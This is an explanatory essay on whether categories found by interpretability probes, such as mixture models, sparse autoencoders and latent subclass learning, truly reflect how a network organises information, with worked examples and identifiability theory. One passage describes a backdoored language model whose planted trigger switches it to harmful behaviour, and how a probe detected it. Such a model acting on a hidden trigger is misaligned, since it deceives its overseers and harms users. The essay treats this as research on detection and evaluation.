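# Can structure found by a probe be trusted as evidence about a neural network's internals?

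## Probes, mixtures and the claims made from them

A probe is a separate model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to read information from it, without changing the network. Most probes look for a property that the researcher picked in advance, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. A structure-finding probe instead sorts the activity into categories, regions or features that nobody specified, and researchers often present the result as the way the network organises information. That description is hard to verify because a structure-finding probe nearly always returns something. Its accuracy matters because researchers also use probes to look for deception and other dangerous behaviour in language models.

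### Activations and linear probes

A neural network performs a long sequence of arithmetic operations, using numbers called weights that it learns from training data. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long.

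In transformers, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds its own output to what came before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer $\ell$ as, in slightly simplified notation,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $a_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_k$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. The initial vector remains a term in the sum at every layer.

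A linear probe computes a prediction $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ from an activation $h$. Researchers fit the weights $W$ and the bias $b$ on labelled examples, and $g$ converts the raw score into, for instance, a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the probe draws one flat boundary through the space of activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical result, a linear classifier for true and false statements. With some preprocessing, it judged 94 percent of unseen statements correctly from the activations at layer 12 of Meta's language model Llama-3-8B.

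Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. A probe gives each input a score, and AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many inputs at the cut-off its user chose.

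### From given labels to unnamed categories

A probe trained on labels can find only the properties that someone chose to label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this as a limitation because it restricts research to existing annotated datasets and to properties that seemed relevant beforehand. Belinkov mentions one isolated attempt to avoid it. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave their probe only a yes-or-no label, such as whether a phrase names an entity, and let it divide the "yes" cases into unnamed classes, a technique they call latent subclass learning. In Google's language model BERT, the classes separated out dates, although no label mentioned them. They described such classes as the network's "latent ontology", meaning its own set of categories.

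Other methods dispense with labels altogether. The two that matter most here are mixture models and sparse autoencoders.

### Mixture models

A mixture model treats a cloud of data points as the pooled output of several simpler distributions. Its density is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, f(x \mid \theta_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of components, $f(x \mid \theta_k)$ is the density of component $k$, and $\theta_k$ holds its parameters (for a bell-shaped Gaussian component, its centre and spread). The weights $\pi_k$ are positive and add up to one. One can picture each point arising in two steps: chance picks a component with probability $\pi_k$, then draws the point from it. The analyst sees the points but not the picks. In the general problem, as *On the posterior distribution of the number of components* (2004) sets it out, the analyst does not know the number of components, their weights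 or their densities either.

Once the model has its parameters, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a particular point came from component $k$. Statisticians call it the component's responsibility for the point:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k f(x \mid \theta_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j f(x \mid \theta_j)}$$

Suppose the data lie on a line and the model has two Gaussian components, both with standard deviation 1. Component A is centred at 0 with weight 0.7, and component B is centred at 3 with weight 0.3. At $x = 1$ the density of A is 0.242 and that of B is 0.054. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.169 and 0.016, which add up to 0.186, so A's responsibility is 0.169/0.186, or 0.91. The same calculation at two other points gives the rest of the table.

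| Point | Weighted density, A | Weighted density, B | Responsibility of A | Responsibility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.169 | 0.016 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| x = 2 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| x = 10 | about 5 × 10⁻²³ | about 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 0 | about 1 |

The two responsibilities are equal near $x = 1.78$, somewhat closer to B's centre because A has the larger weight. In the last row, the point at 10 lies seven standard deviations from the nearer centre and fits neither component, yet the model assigns it to B with near certainty. This happens because responsibilities always add up to one, so they compare the components with each other and don't show whether all of them fit badly. A responsibility of 0.99 can therefore be trusted only as far as the assumption that the model is right.

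Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this idea to language models at scale. They fitted 12 mixtures to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. They used 100 million activations for each mixture and set $K$ themselves at roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000. Each component is a Gaussian region with its own centre and its own ten main directions of variation. One region in Llama covers film genres, and another covers uses of the word "National". They write that these units "reflect how the model organizes information in its latent space", but a good fit does not by itself establish this.

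### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a different picture. It does not place an activation in a region but rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b_d$$

Each column of $D$ is one direction, or feature, and each entry of $z$ gives the amount of that feature in the activation $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets many entries of $z$ to zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the total amount of feature activity, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ to balance them. Researchers name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs on which each one is most active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites features that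 earlier work had matched to the Golden Gate Bridge and to Hebrew script.

### Where a found structure can come from

Suppose a probe finds a neat group of activations that all correspond to dates. The group may result from the input data, the trained weights, the probe, or some combination of these.

Dates already resemble one another in the text, and a network will almost inevitably preserve some of that resemblance, if only because $h_0$ stays in the sum. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language model computes for a sentence hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does, so finding that information in the network is not news. The network can still arrange the information more conveniently, and training may well have led it to do so,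 for instance by bringing the vectors for dates closer together because similar words tend to follow them. The untrained architecture can contribute as well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggest that text may already have the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, and that networks with random weights may preserve or even amplify it.

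The structure a probe finds depends partly on the probe's form, settings and labels. Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space; the common ReLU version assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. The settings include $K$ and $\lambda$. Even crude labels matter. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the yes-or-no question determined which inputs the probe would divide.

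Freezing a network prevents it from adapting to a probe, but the probe can still impose structure of its own. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attached a probe to V-JEPA 2, a frozen video network from Meta, and had it replace each activation with the nearest of eight learned symbols. Liu argues that because the network was frozen, any symbolic structure is "attributable entirely" to the network and not to the probe. This claim is too strong, because a nearest-symbol rule assigns symbols whatever the activations look like, and Liu concedes that the method has a built-in tendency to force clusters. Symbol frequencies differed between kinds of action, but symbol and action shared at most 0.117 bits of information out of a possible 3, and Liu describes graded variation rather than categorical boundaries. The link between symbols and actions is better evidence, since the probe had no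 access to action labels. However, the videos also differ between actions, and an untrained network might have passed on some of that difference.

### Four claims of rising strength

Reports of discovered structure tend to conflate claims that need quite different evidence. It helps to state each claim separately, here for the group of dates.

| Claim | What it means for the dates | Checks that bear on it |
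|---|---|---|
| The activations have this structure | Dates form a distinct group, not a slice that the probe cut from a continuum | Whether the data single out one decomposition; how many components they support; whether the method recovers planted structure; whether the group returns on refitting |
| Training produced it | An untrained network that processes the same texts shows no such group | A null test with the same probe on a network with random weights |
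| The network uses it | Moving an activation into or out of the group changes the output as expected | Interventions that remove, add or swap the structure while the network runs |
| It is the concept its name suggests | The group follows dates, not digits or capital letters | Fresh data in which the concept and its usual companions come apart |

The claims grow more ambitious down the table, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A direction may track dates very well even if the network does not use it, and a network may use structure that was there before training. The claims are also hard to tell apart because papers use the word "represents" differently. *Representation in large language models* (2025) attributes to Harding the view that a network represents a feature only if it uses the information to perform its task. Many probing papers use the word for anything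 a probe can read.

High accuracy supports only part of the claim about the activations, namely that they contain the information in a form this probe can extract. A low score is not reliable evidence that the information is absent because, as Barez and colleagues note, the probe may just have been too weak. Probes without labels have no accuracy to report, so researchers use measures of fit such as likelihood or reconstruction error instead. These measure how well the chosen form fits the data, but a different form might fit equally well.

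A probe's score is weak evidence of what a network learned in training unless it is compared with the score from an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) probed an untrained BERT with random weights and could still predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

A probe's score does not show whether the network uses the property the probe reads, because researchers fit the probe to activations they have already computed, and the fit does not depend on what the later layers do. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed an easily readable property from the activations and the network's performance did not necessarily fall much. The 94 percent score for true and false statements has the same limit. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes from such probes that the model determines a statement's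 truth in its early to middle steps. The score establishes that a simple boundary separates true from false statements there, but later layers may not use it.

A probe can also score highly by detecting the wrong concept. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested a probe for malicious prompts on Google's Gemma-3-27b-it. The probe classified 100 percent of test prompts from its own datasets correctly, but only 16.5 percent of those from HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. It labelled most of the HarmBench requests harmless, so it had learned to detect something other than harmfulness in general.

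Even when a probe works on new inputs, it may not measure what it is named after. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a model with a planted backdoor, so that a trigger in the prompt switches it to harmful behaviour. A direction computed from simple contrasts, such as "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid's group attributed this to triggered and ordinary activations being so far apart that many directions separate them. If many directions would have worked, this one's success is poor evidence that it measures danger.

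## What the probe itself contributes to the categories it finds

Michael and colleagues found their class of dates in BERT with latent subclass learning, a technique from 2020. Both the technique and the networks they applied it to are now mostly of historical interest. Latent subclass learning is still a good case for working out what a structure-finding probe adds to its own results, because its core can be written in a few lines of algebra and the paper reports how the main settings changed the categories.

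### The classifier and its two regularisers

Where an ordinary linear probe computes one score for a yes-or-no question, latent subclass learning computes $N$ scores from its input vector $x$, one for each unnamed class, and pools them:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\Big)$$

Here $W_i$ holds the weights for class $i$, and the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the pooled score into a probability. One high score is enough to make the sum large, so the answer is "yes" for any input that fits at least one class well. After training, each input goes to the class with the highest score, and the probability of class $i$ is its share of the sum, $p_i(x) = e^{W_i x} / \sum_j e^{W_j x}$.

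These shares resemble the responsibilities of a mixture model. Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025) point out in *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* that a linear classifier of this kind is the counterpart of a mixture of Gaussians with equal variances, because both separate their groups with flat boundaries. The flatness is an assumption built into the probe.

Nothing in the formula makes the probe use more than one class, so Michael and colleagues added two penalties, or regularisers. Both rely on entropy, $H$, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log N$ when all $N$ classes have equal shares. If $\bar p$ stands for the class probabilities averaged over a batch of inputs, the penalties are

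$$L_{\text{be}} = \log N - H(\bar p), \qquad L_{\text{ie}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, H(p(x))$$

The first is low when the probe uses all its classes about equally. The second is low when it puts each input into one class with near certainty. Training minimises the yes-or-no loss plus $\alpha L_{\text{be}} + \beta L_{\text{ie}}$. When $\alpha = \beta$, the two penalties add up to

$$\alpha\big(\log N - [H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_x\, H(p(x))]\big) = \alpha\big(\log N - I(x; C)\big)$$

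where $I(x; C)$ is the mutual information between the input and its class $C$, the average amount that an input reveals about the class it will land in. Equal weights therefore reward mutual information directly. Michael and colleagues note this and present it as an advantage, since it encourages the classes to carry as much information as possible about the data.

### The categories in ELMo and BERT

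Michael and colleagues put the new classifier on top of a reimplementation of the probe from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which labels phrases from a frozen network's activations. They applied it mainly to BERT-large and to ELMo, a 2018 network with recurrent layers. For the named-entity task, the "yes" examples were phrases that name something, such as a person, an organisation or a date, and the "no" examples were other noun phrases. All probes had 32 classes. The researchers trained each probe five times and kept the run whose classes agreed best with those of the other four.

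The $x$ in the formula is an activation that the probe has already processed. The probe takes a learned average over the network's layers, then another over the words of the phrase, and passes the result through its own hidden layer. Michael and colleagues chose the smallest hidden layer that kept at least 97 percent of the best yes-or-no accuracy. This limits the processing but does not remove it, so the probe still partly shapes the space it divides.

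They used a score called B-cubed to compare the classes with the entity types that human annotators had assigned (the gold labels). For each phrase, precision is the share of phrases in its class that have the same gold label, and recall is the share of phrases with that gold label that are in its class. F1 combines the two.

| Gold label | F1 in ELMo | F1 in BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| PERSON | .81 | .48 |
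| DATE | .38 | .70 |
| ORGANISATION | .35 | .54 |
| PERCENT | .28 | .60 |
| EVENT | .02 | .03 |
| LAW | .01 | .02 |

In both networks the classes also separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones. The annotators' labels distinguish cardinal from ordinal numbers, but not small numbers from large ones.

### What the settings did

Michael and colleagues tried each regulariser alone and in combination on BERT-large. The table gives their results for named entities. The effective number of classes is the exponential of the entropy of the final assignments, so seven equally used classes count as 7.00. The next column uses a similar calculation for single inputs to show how many classes the probe spreads a typical input across.

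| Regularisers | Effective classes | Classes per input | F1 against gold | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 1.45 | .41 | .96 |
| Even use of classes | 4.78 | 31.23 | .27 | .96 |
| Certainty about each input | 1.00 | 1.00 | .23 | .93 |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | .48 | .88 |

For the same network and the same phrases, the probe finds fewer than three categories or as many as seven, depending on the regularisers. Using both regularisers also triples the probe's error rate on its intended task, from 4 to 12 percent. For grammatical relations between words, the effective number of classes rose from 3.50 to 14.96 while accuracy fell from .94 to .86. A statement such as "BERT has about seven kinds of entity" should therefore include the regulariser settings.

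The settings also depended on the gold labels. For each row of the table, the researchers picked the values that gave the best F1 against gold, then set $\alpha = \beta = 1.5$ for all the main experiments. This somewhat weakens the description of the method as free of fine-grained labels. Two coefficients cannot encode a definition of "date", so tuning them did not create the DATE class. But it could easily have influenced how fine the probe's categories were, since the gold annotation has 9.71 effective classes and matching it favours fine categories over coarse ones. This objection applies less to the PERSON result in ELMo because the tuning used only BERT.

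### Splitting a class costs nothing

The yes-or-no labels put almost no limit on the number of classes. To see why, give each class a bias, a constant $b_i$ added to its score. (The published formula has none, but the hidden layer can supply one by keeping one of its outputs constant.) Now replace class $i$ with two copies that have the same weights and a bias of $b_i - \log 2$ each. Together they contribute

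$$2\, e^{W_i x + b_i - \log 2} = e^{W_i x + b_i}$$

which is exactly what the single class contributed. Every prediction stays the same for every possible input. The argument works for any number of copies, with $\log m$ in place of $\log 2$, so no amount of yes-or-no data can show whether there is one class or thirty-two. Statisticians would call the number of classes unidentifiable from these labels.

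The second row of the ablation comes close to this case. With only the even-use penalty, the probe spread a typical input over 31.23 of its 32 classes, so the classes were nearly copies of one another. Accuracy was .96, the same as without regularisers.

Exact copies earn nothing when $\alpha = \beta$, because they raise both entropies by the same amount and leave the mutual information where it was. To earn the reward the copies must respond to different inputs. Suppose one copy gets weights $W_i + v$ and the other $W_i - v$, with biases lowered by $\log 2$ as before. Their joint contribution becomes

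$$e^{W_i x + b_i} \cosh(v \cdot x)$$

and the score of the pair rises by $\log\cosh(v \cdot x)$, which is zero on the boundary between the copies and grows on both sides of it. For a phrase that is clearly an entity this hardly matters: raising the score from 6 to 8 moves the probability from 0.998 to 0.9997. For a phrase that is not an entity, a rise from −2 to 0 moves it from 0.12 to 0.5. Dividing the positive examples is thus cheap as long as the division does not spill over onto the negative ones. Some spillover may explain why accuracy fell once both regularisers were on.

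Two probes with the same accuracy on their labelled task can have quite different categories inside them, as an experiment with a very similar classifier shows. In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) merged the ten classes of a standard image collection into two groups of five and trained a network to tell the groups apart, with five unnamed subclasses per group. Accuracy on this task was 94.2 percent both with and without an extra loss that spreads examples over the subclasses. However, agreement between the subclasses and the original ten classes was 39.3 percent without the loss and 64.6 percent with it. Guessing within the right group would give 20 percent.

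### A reward for cutting where there is no gap

Arbitrary categories can still have positive mutual information with the input. Mutual information is zero only when the categories are independent of the input, so any division that depends on the input scores above zero, even a division of a cloud of points that has no groups in it.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1 and fall into two classes, with $p_1(x) = \sigma(kx)$. The boundary lies at zero, and $k$ sets its steepness. Each class gets half the inputs, so $H(\bar p)$ is 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 bit minus the average uncertainty about an input's class. For steep boundaries, that uncertainty is about $2.37/k$ bits. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for data with a real gap, spread evenly from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.

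| Steepness $k$ | Mutual information, no gap | Mutual information, gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 10 | 0.76 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 100 | 0.98 bits | 1.00 bits |

The loss favours placing a moderately steep boundary in a gap in the data, because a boundary that runs through the data leaves nearby inputs uncertain, and the loss penalizes uncertainty. *Turtle shell clustering* (2026) describes this penalty as the term that keeps boundaries off the data points. As the boundary steepens, however, fewer inputs lie close enough to it to matter, and the advantage of the gap shrinks from 0.23 bits to 0.02. Training can steepen a boundary by enlarging the weights, and the published loss has no term to discourage this. In the "both" row of the ablation, a typical input was spread over only 1.10 classes, which suggests that the boundaries had become sharp.

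In many dimensions there are even more cuts to choose from, because every flat cut through the centre of a round cloud halves it and earns the same reward. Which one a probe ends up with depends on where its training started. Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, show that maximising mutual information can fail even when real groups exist. For data from two equal Gaussians, a sharp boundary in the wrong place has the same mutual information as the correct one, provided that it also halves the data. The later tutorial takes an extreme case, in which each point from three Gaussians can be assigned to any cluster regardless of its position. The clusters that maximise mutual information then match none of the three Gaussians. A probe whose scores depend smoothly on the activations has much less freedom, but how much less depends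 on its hidden layer and its training, which are not properties of the network under study.

The reward also depends on how common a category is. The reward for separating out a category that makes up 1 percent of the inputs is at most 0.08 bits, whereas the reward for splitting a category of 20 percent into two arbitrary halves is up to 0.2 bits. Michael and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores for EVENT, LAW and LANGUAGE to a lack of specialised world knowledge in the networks. These labels are also rare in the annotated texts, and a probe that gets a larger reward for halving the dates than for isolating the laws would also produce near-zero scores.

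Coreference is a real example of the problem. The task is to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, so the gold annotation has a single "yes" category. The probe divided that category into 13.6 to 15.6 effective classes across five networks. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find fine-grained structure behind binary labels. It may have done so here, since pairs with a pronoun plausibly differ from pairs of names. But the loss rewards a division into many classes whether or not distinct kinds of pairs exist, and there are no finer gold labels to compare the classes with, so we cannot tell from their number alone whether the probe found real structure.

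### How strong is a category found without labels?

Michael and colleagues argue that a supervised probe with many labels can succeed by combining weak patterns that play no important part in the network. They never gave their own probe the distinction between a person and a date, so a class that matches PERSON must have been "essentially *invented* without direct supervision". They conclude that agreement with a known category is strong evidence that the category, or something close to it, is a prominent feature of the activations. They don't claim the converse, and they acknowledge that the method may miss existing structure.

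The agreement is better than chance. Two randomly chosen entities share a type 13 percent of the time, so putting all entities into one class gives a precision of .13. Sorting them at random into seven equal classes would give the same precision and a recall of one in seven, or .14. The probe in the ablation reached a precision of .43 and a recall of .54. The same type of probe with the same settings also picked out persons in ELMo and dates in BERT, a difference that a pure artefact of the probe would not explain. Müller and colleagues show that a method of this kind can recover real classes, though they tested it under favourable conditions. The ten image classes were equally common and the network had exactly five subclasses for each group of five, so the data met the assumption of even use. The researchers also trained the whole network along with the subclasses, which a probe on frozen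 activations cannot do.

Random sorting is nevertheless too weak a baseline. An arbitrary partition of activation space would also outperform it, because phrases with similar words have similar activations regardless of what the network has learned. The informative comparison is with an untrained network, but *Asking without Telling* does not include one in its main text or appendices. Its lexical baseline gives the probe BERT's word vectors before any layer has added context, and those vectors were themselves learned in training.

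This baseline is useful for named entities. Its probe reached a yes-or-no accuracy of .74 (against .86 for the full BERT-large) and an F1 of .26 (against .50), so the layers above the word vectors clearly contribute to the categories. The baseline is less useful for the other tasks. On four of the seven tasks, its accuracy was between .46 and .50, about what guessing gives on balanced data, and a probe that fails at its own task gives little evidence about which categories would appear by default.

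The layers' contribution need not come from training. Tenney and colleagues had included the missing control in their own study, a copy of ELMo with random matrices in place of all learned weights above the word vectors. Supervised probes did significantly better on this copy than on the word vectors alone. The learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of ELMo's total improvement, and the untrained architecture accounted for the rest. If the unnamed classes behave similarly, part of the rise from .26 to .50 would appear in a network that had learned nothing about context, but these experiments don't show how much.

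In the same study, probes trained with full labels on BERT-large's word vectors alone identified entity types with an F1 of 91.8, compared with 96.5 when they could use the upper layers. (This F1 counts correct labels and is not on the same scale as B-cubed.) Since the word vectors already held most of the information, latent subclass learning's poor result on them must come from how that information is arranged. This supports the claim by Michael and colleagues that the probe responds to how prominent a distinction is, and not just to whether it is present. What makes a distinction prominent remains unclear. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may show persons less clearly because its tokeniser breaks rare names into pieces, which would be an effect of preprocessing and not of any category that BERT learned.

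So the DATE result is good evidence that a simple boundary can separate dates from other entities in BERT's activations, but much weaker evidence that training made them separable.

### Removing the labels does not remove the probe

The tutorial by Ohl and colleagues observes that methods like these only appear to avoid assumptions about the shape of the data, since the assumptions "remain and are hidden in other details", especially in the objective. Several papers have argued that a probe without labels avoids the problem entirely.

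In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) criticise supervised probes because it is unclear whether the properties they find belong to the network or come from the labels. Their method assigns every word in a sentence to one of 2,000 unnamed states and trains a small decoder to rebuild the sentence from those states. Because it uses no labels, they call its results "more intrinsic" to the model. They then checked the states against grammatical annotation and counted a state as aligned with a tag if at least 90 percent of its words had that tag.

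Their baseline undermines the claim. They replaced the states' learned vectors with random ones, which matched BERT's activations only in mean and variance, and kept them fixed. The random version still produced 392 states aligned with parts of speech, covering 53.02 percent of all words. The version fitted to BERT's last layer produced 804, covering 53.23 percent. For grammatical relations, the random states covered more of the text than BERT's, 52.36 percent against 42.62. Fu and Lapata attribute the random result to the power of the decoder. BERT's activations do contribute something, since they yielded about twice as many aligned states, but the method covered about as much text or more without locating any landmarks in BERT's space.

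Labels also influenced this result indirectly, as they had in latent subclass learning. Fu and Lapata chose a number of states between 100, which seemed too coarse, and 10,000, which seemed too fine, and kept the trained version with the most aligned tags. They concede that this selection introduces a slight bias, but consider it far smaller than the bias of training separate supervised probes. They are probably right, but the selection still makes the result less intrinsic than the term "intrinsic" suggests.

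The details of Liu's probe are also evidence against the claim that its symbols come entirely from V-JEPA 2. A trained layer reshapes the activations before the probe assigns symbols, and every 200 training steps the probe replaces symbols that have fallen out of use, which encourages variety much as the even-use penalty does. The symbols collapsed under two of the three combinations of settings Liu tried. When Liu averaged the activations within each frame instead of keeping every position separate, one of the three contrasts between actions was no longer significant ($p = 0.357$).

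The control in that study could not have revealed an effect of the probe. Liu fed random noise through the system and found no association between symbols and action labels. Noise has no relation to the labels, so the association would be absent even if the probe had divided the noise into eight arbitrary regions. Showing the same videos to an untrained copy of the network would have tested for such an effect. The effects Liu reports are also fragile. All five actions mostly received the same symbol, and archery differed from bowling only in that about 10 percent of the bowling videos, or one video out of nine or ten, received a different symbol. The $p$-values are very small because the tests counted the 1,568 positions in each video as independent observations, as Liu acknowledges.

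An objective can also appear to single out one concept when it admits many. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a label-free probe for truth called contrast-consistent search. It takes each question in two versions, one answered "yes" ($x^+$) and one answered "no" ($x^-$), and looks for a direction whose probabilities behave like those of a statement and its negation. The central term of the loss is

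$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2$$

and a second term rules out the evasive solution of answering 0.5 every time. The paper argues that few features other than truth have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features have it. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, for instance whether it is longer than ten words. For long questions, let the probe output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version, and do the reverse for short ones. Both terms of the loss are then zero, and the probe has measured length. In their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found settings where such methods predicted some other prominent feature instead of what the model knew.

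Even a method with no training depends on design choices. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) groups words by recording only whether each number in an activation is positive or negative and counting the positions where two words differ. In the search without labels, it measures the sign relative to the average over the vocabulary rather than zero, because numbers that are positive for most words would otherwise dominate every comparison. This correction is sensible, but it changes many of the signs in those positions and so can change which words count as neighbours.

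For sparse autoencoders, the corresponding choice is how to define a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares dictionaries that treat concepts as directions with dictionaries that treat them as points. If a concept's activations form a ring, the first kind can recover it as a few directions whose combinations contain the ring, and the second as a set of points spaced around it. The designs also differ in what they miss. According to Hindupur and colleagues, TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each input, assume that concepts are separated by angle and all have the same number of dimensions. A concept that breaks those assumptions may be missing from the dictionary even though the network represents it clearly.

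## Check whether the data single out one decomposition

The yes-or-no labels in latent subclass learning do not determine the number of classes, and mixture models and sparse autoencoders can have the same problem in less obvious forms. Before interpreting a component or a feature, a researcher needs to know whether a different decomposition would fit the activations equally well. Statisticians have studied this question for mixtures since the 1960s, and for some models they can answer it without any data.

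### Identifiability and label switching

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes, in *Identifiability of latent class models with many observed variables*, stress that this definition assumes the distribution is known exactly, as if the sample were infinite. Identifiability therefore sets an upper limit on what anyone can learn from data, because no sample is large enough to separate two sets of parameters that give the same distribution.

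Read literally, the definition rules out every mixture, because swapping the labels of the components doesn't change the mixture. For example, a mixture with weight 0.7 on a Gaussian centred at 0 and weight 0.3 on one centred at 3 is the same whichever component is listed first. A mixture of $r$ components has $r!$ such orderings. Statisticians call this label switching, treat it as harmless, and require uniqueness only up to the order of the components. But component 412 in one fit need not correspond to component 412 in another, so anyone comparing two fits must match the components by their content.

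### Two explanations of the same symbols

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example of a more serious failure that is small enough to check by hand. Each observation is one of two symbols, u or v, produced by two hidden categories. In one explanation, category a has weight 3/4 and gives u with probability 2/3, while category b has weight 1/4 and always gives v, so the share of u is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. In the other explanation, each category has weight 1/2, and one always gives u and the other always gives v, so the share of u is again 1/2.

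The two explanations fit equally well but assign the v's to different categories. With uneven categories, the probability that a v came from category a is (3/4 × 1/3) ÷ 1/2 = 1/2, so half of the v's belong with the u's, whereas none do under the clean split. Many other explanations fit too, because the model has three free numbers (one weight and two probabilities) and the data determine only one quantity, the share of u. Any statement about which observations belong together therefore depends on which explanation the analyst chooses.

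### Finite Gaussian mixtures are unique

By contrast, a finite mixture of Gaussians has only one decomposition into Gaussian components. In *Identifiability of Mixtures* (1961), Teicher proved uniqueness for mixtures of certain one-parameter distributions, such as the Poisson. *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (Teicher, 1963) proved the same for finite mixtures of one-dimensional Gaussians, although Gaussian mixtures in general are not identifiable. Squires and Ravikumar trace the multidimensional result to a 1968 paper by Yakowitz and Spragins, whose criterion is linear independence: no weighted sum of distinct components may cancel to zero everywhere.

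The reasoning is short. Suppose two finite Gaussian mixtures on a line have the same density. Subtracting one from the other and grouping identical Gaussians gives

$$\sum_i c_i \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i^2) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x$$

Far to the right, the Gaussian with the largest variance shrinks most slowly. If several share that variance, the one with the rightmost centre does. Its ratio to each of the others grows without limit, so they cannot cancel it and its coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument for the remaining Gaussians shows that every coefficient is zero, so the two mixtures had the same components with the same weights. In more dimensions, the same argument works along a line on which the Gaussians remain distinct. The argument fails for the symbols u and v because every distribution over two symbols is a weighted sum of "always u" and "always v".

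The theorem assumes that the mixture has a finite number of exactly Gaussian components and that the analyst knows the density exactly. Without a finite number of components, the decomposition is not unique. For example, a Gaussian with variance 2 is also a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians with variance 1 whose centres follow a standard Gaussian. A large finite mixture can closely approximate the same density, so a good fit with many narrow components does not rule out one broad group.

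The second assumption matters just as much. *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions* extends the uniqueness results to other families, including the multivariate $t$ distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. But a $t$ distribution is an infinite mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different spreads. Fitting $t$ components may therefore give one group where fitting Gaussians gives several, and the number of Gaussians tends to grow with the sample size. Each decomposition is unique within its family, but neither theorem shows which family is right.

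Even a correct set of Gaussians may not correspond to a set of concepts. Shafran and colleagues examined 670 components from their language-model mixtures and had another model judge whether neighbouring components shared a theme. For 61 percent of the components, at least one of the three nearest neighbours shared the component's theme, and for 20 percent all three did. One such neighbourhood consists of separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise. The uniqueness theorem does not determine whether to group these Gaussians into one category or several.

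### Nearly merged components need very large samples

Uniqueness with an infinite sample is of little use if a rival decomposition fits almost as well. Statisticians call this weak identifiability. Take an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at $-d$ and $d$. A single Gaussian with variance $1 + d^2$ has the same mean and variance and is also symmetric. The first difference appears in the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for any Gaussian and equals

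$$-\frac{2d^4}{(1+d^2)^2}$$

for the mixture. Estimates of kurtosis from $n$ Gaussian observations have a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/n}$. The table gives the sample size at which the difference reaches two standard errors.

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Excess kurtosis | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | about 400 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 15,000 |
| 0.5 | −0.007 | 2 million |
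| 0.2 | −0.0002 | 2.5 billion |

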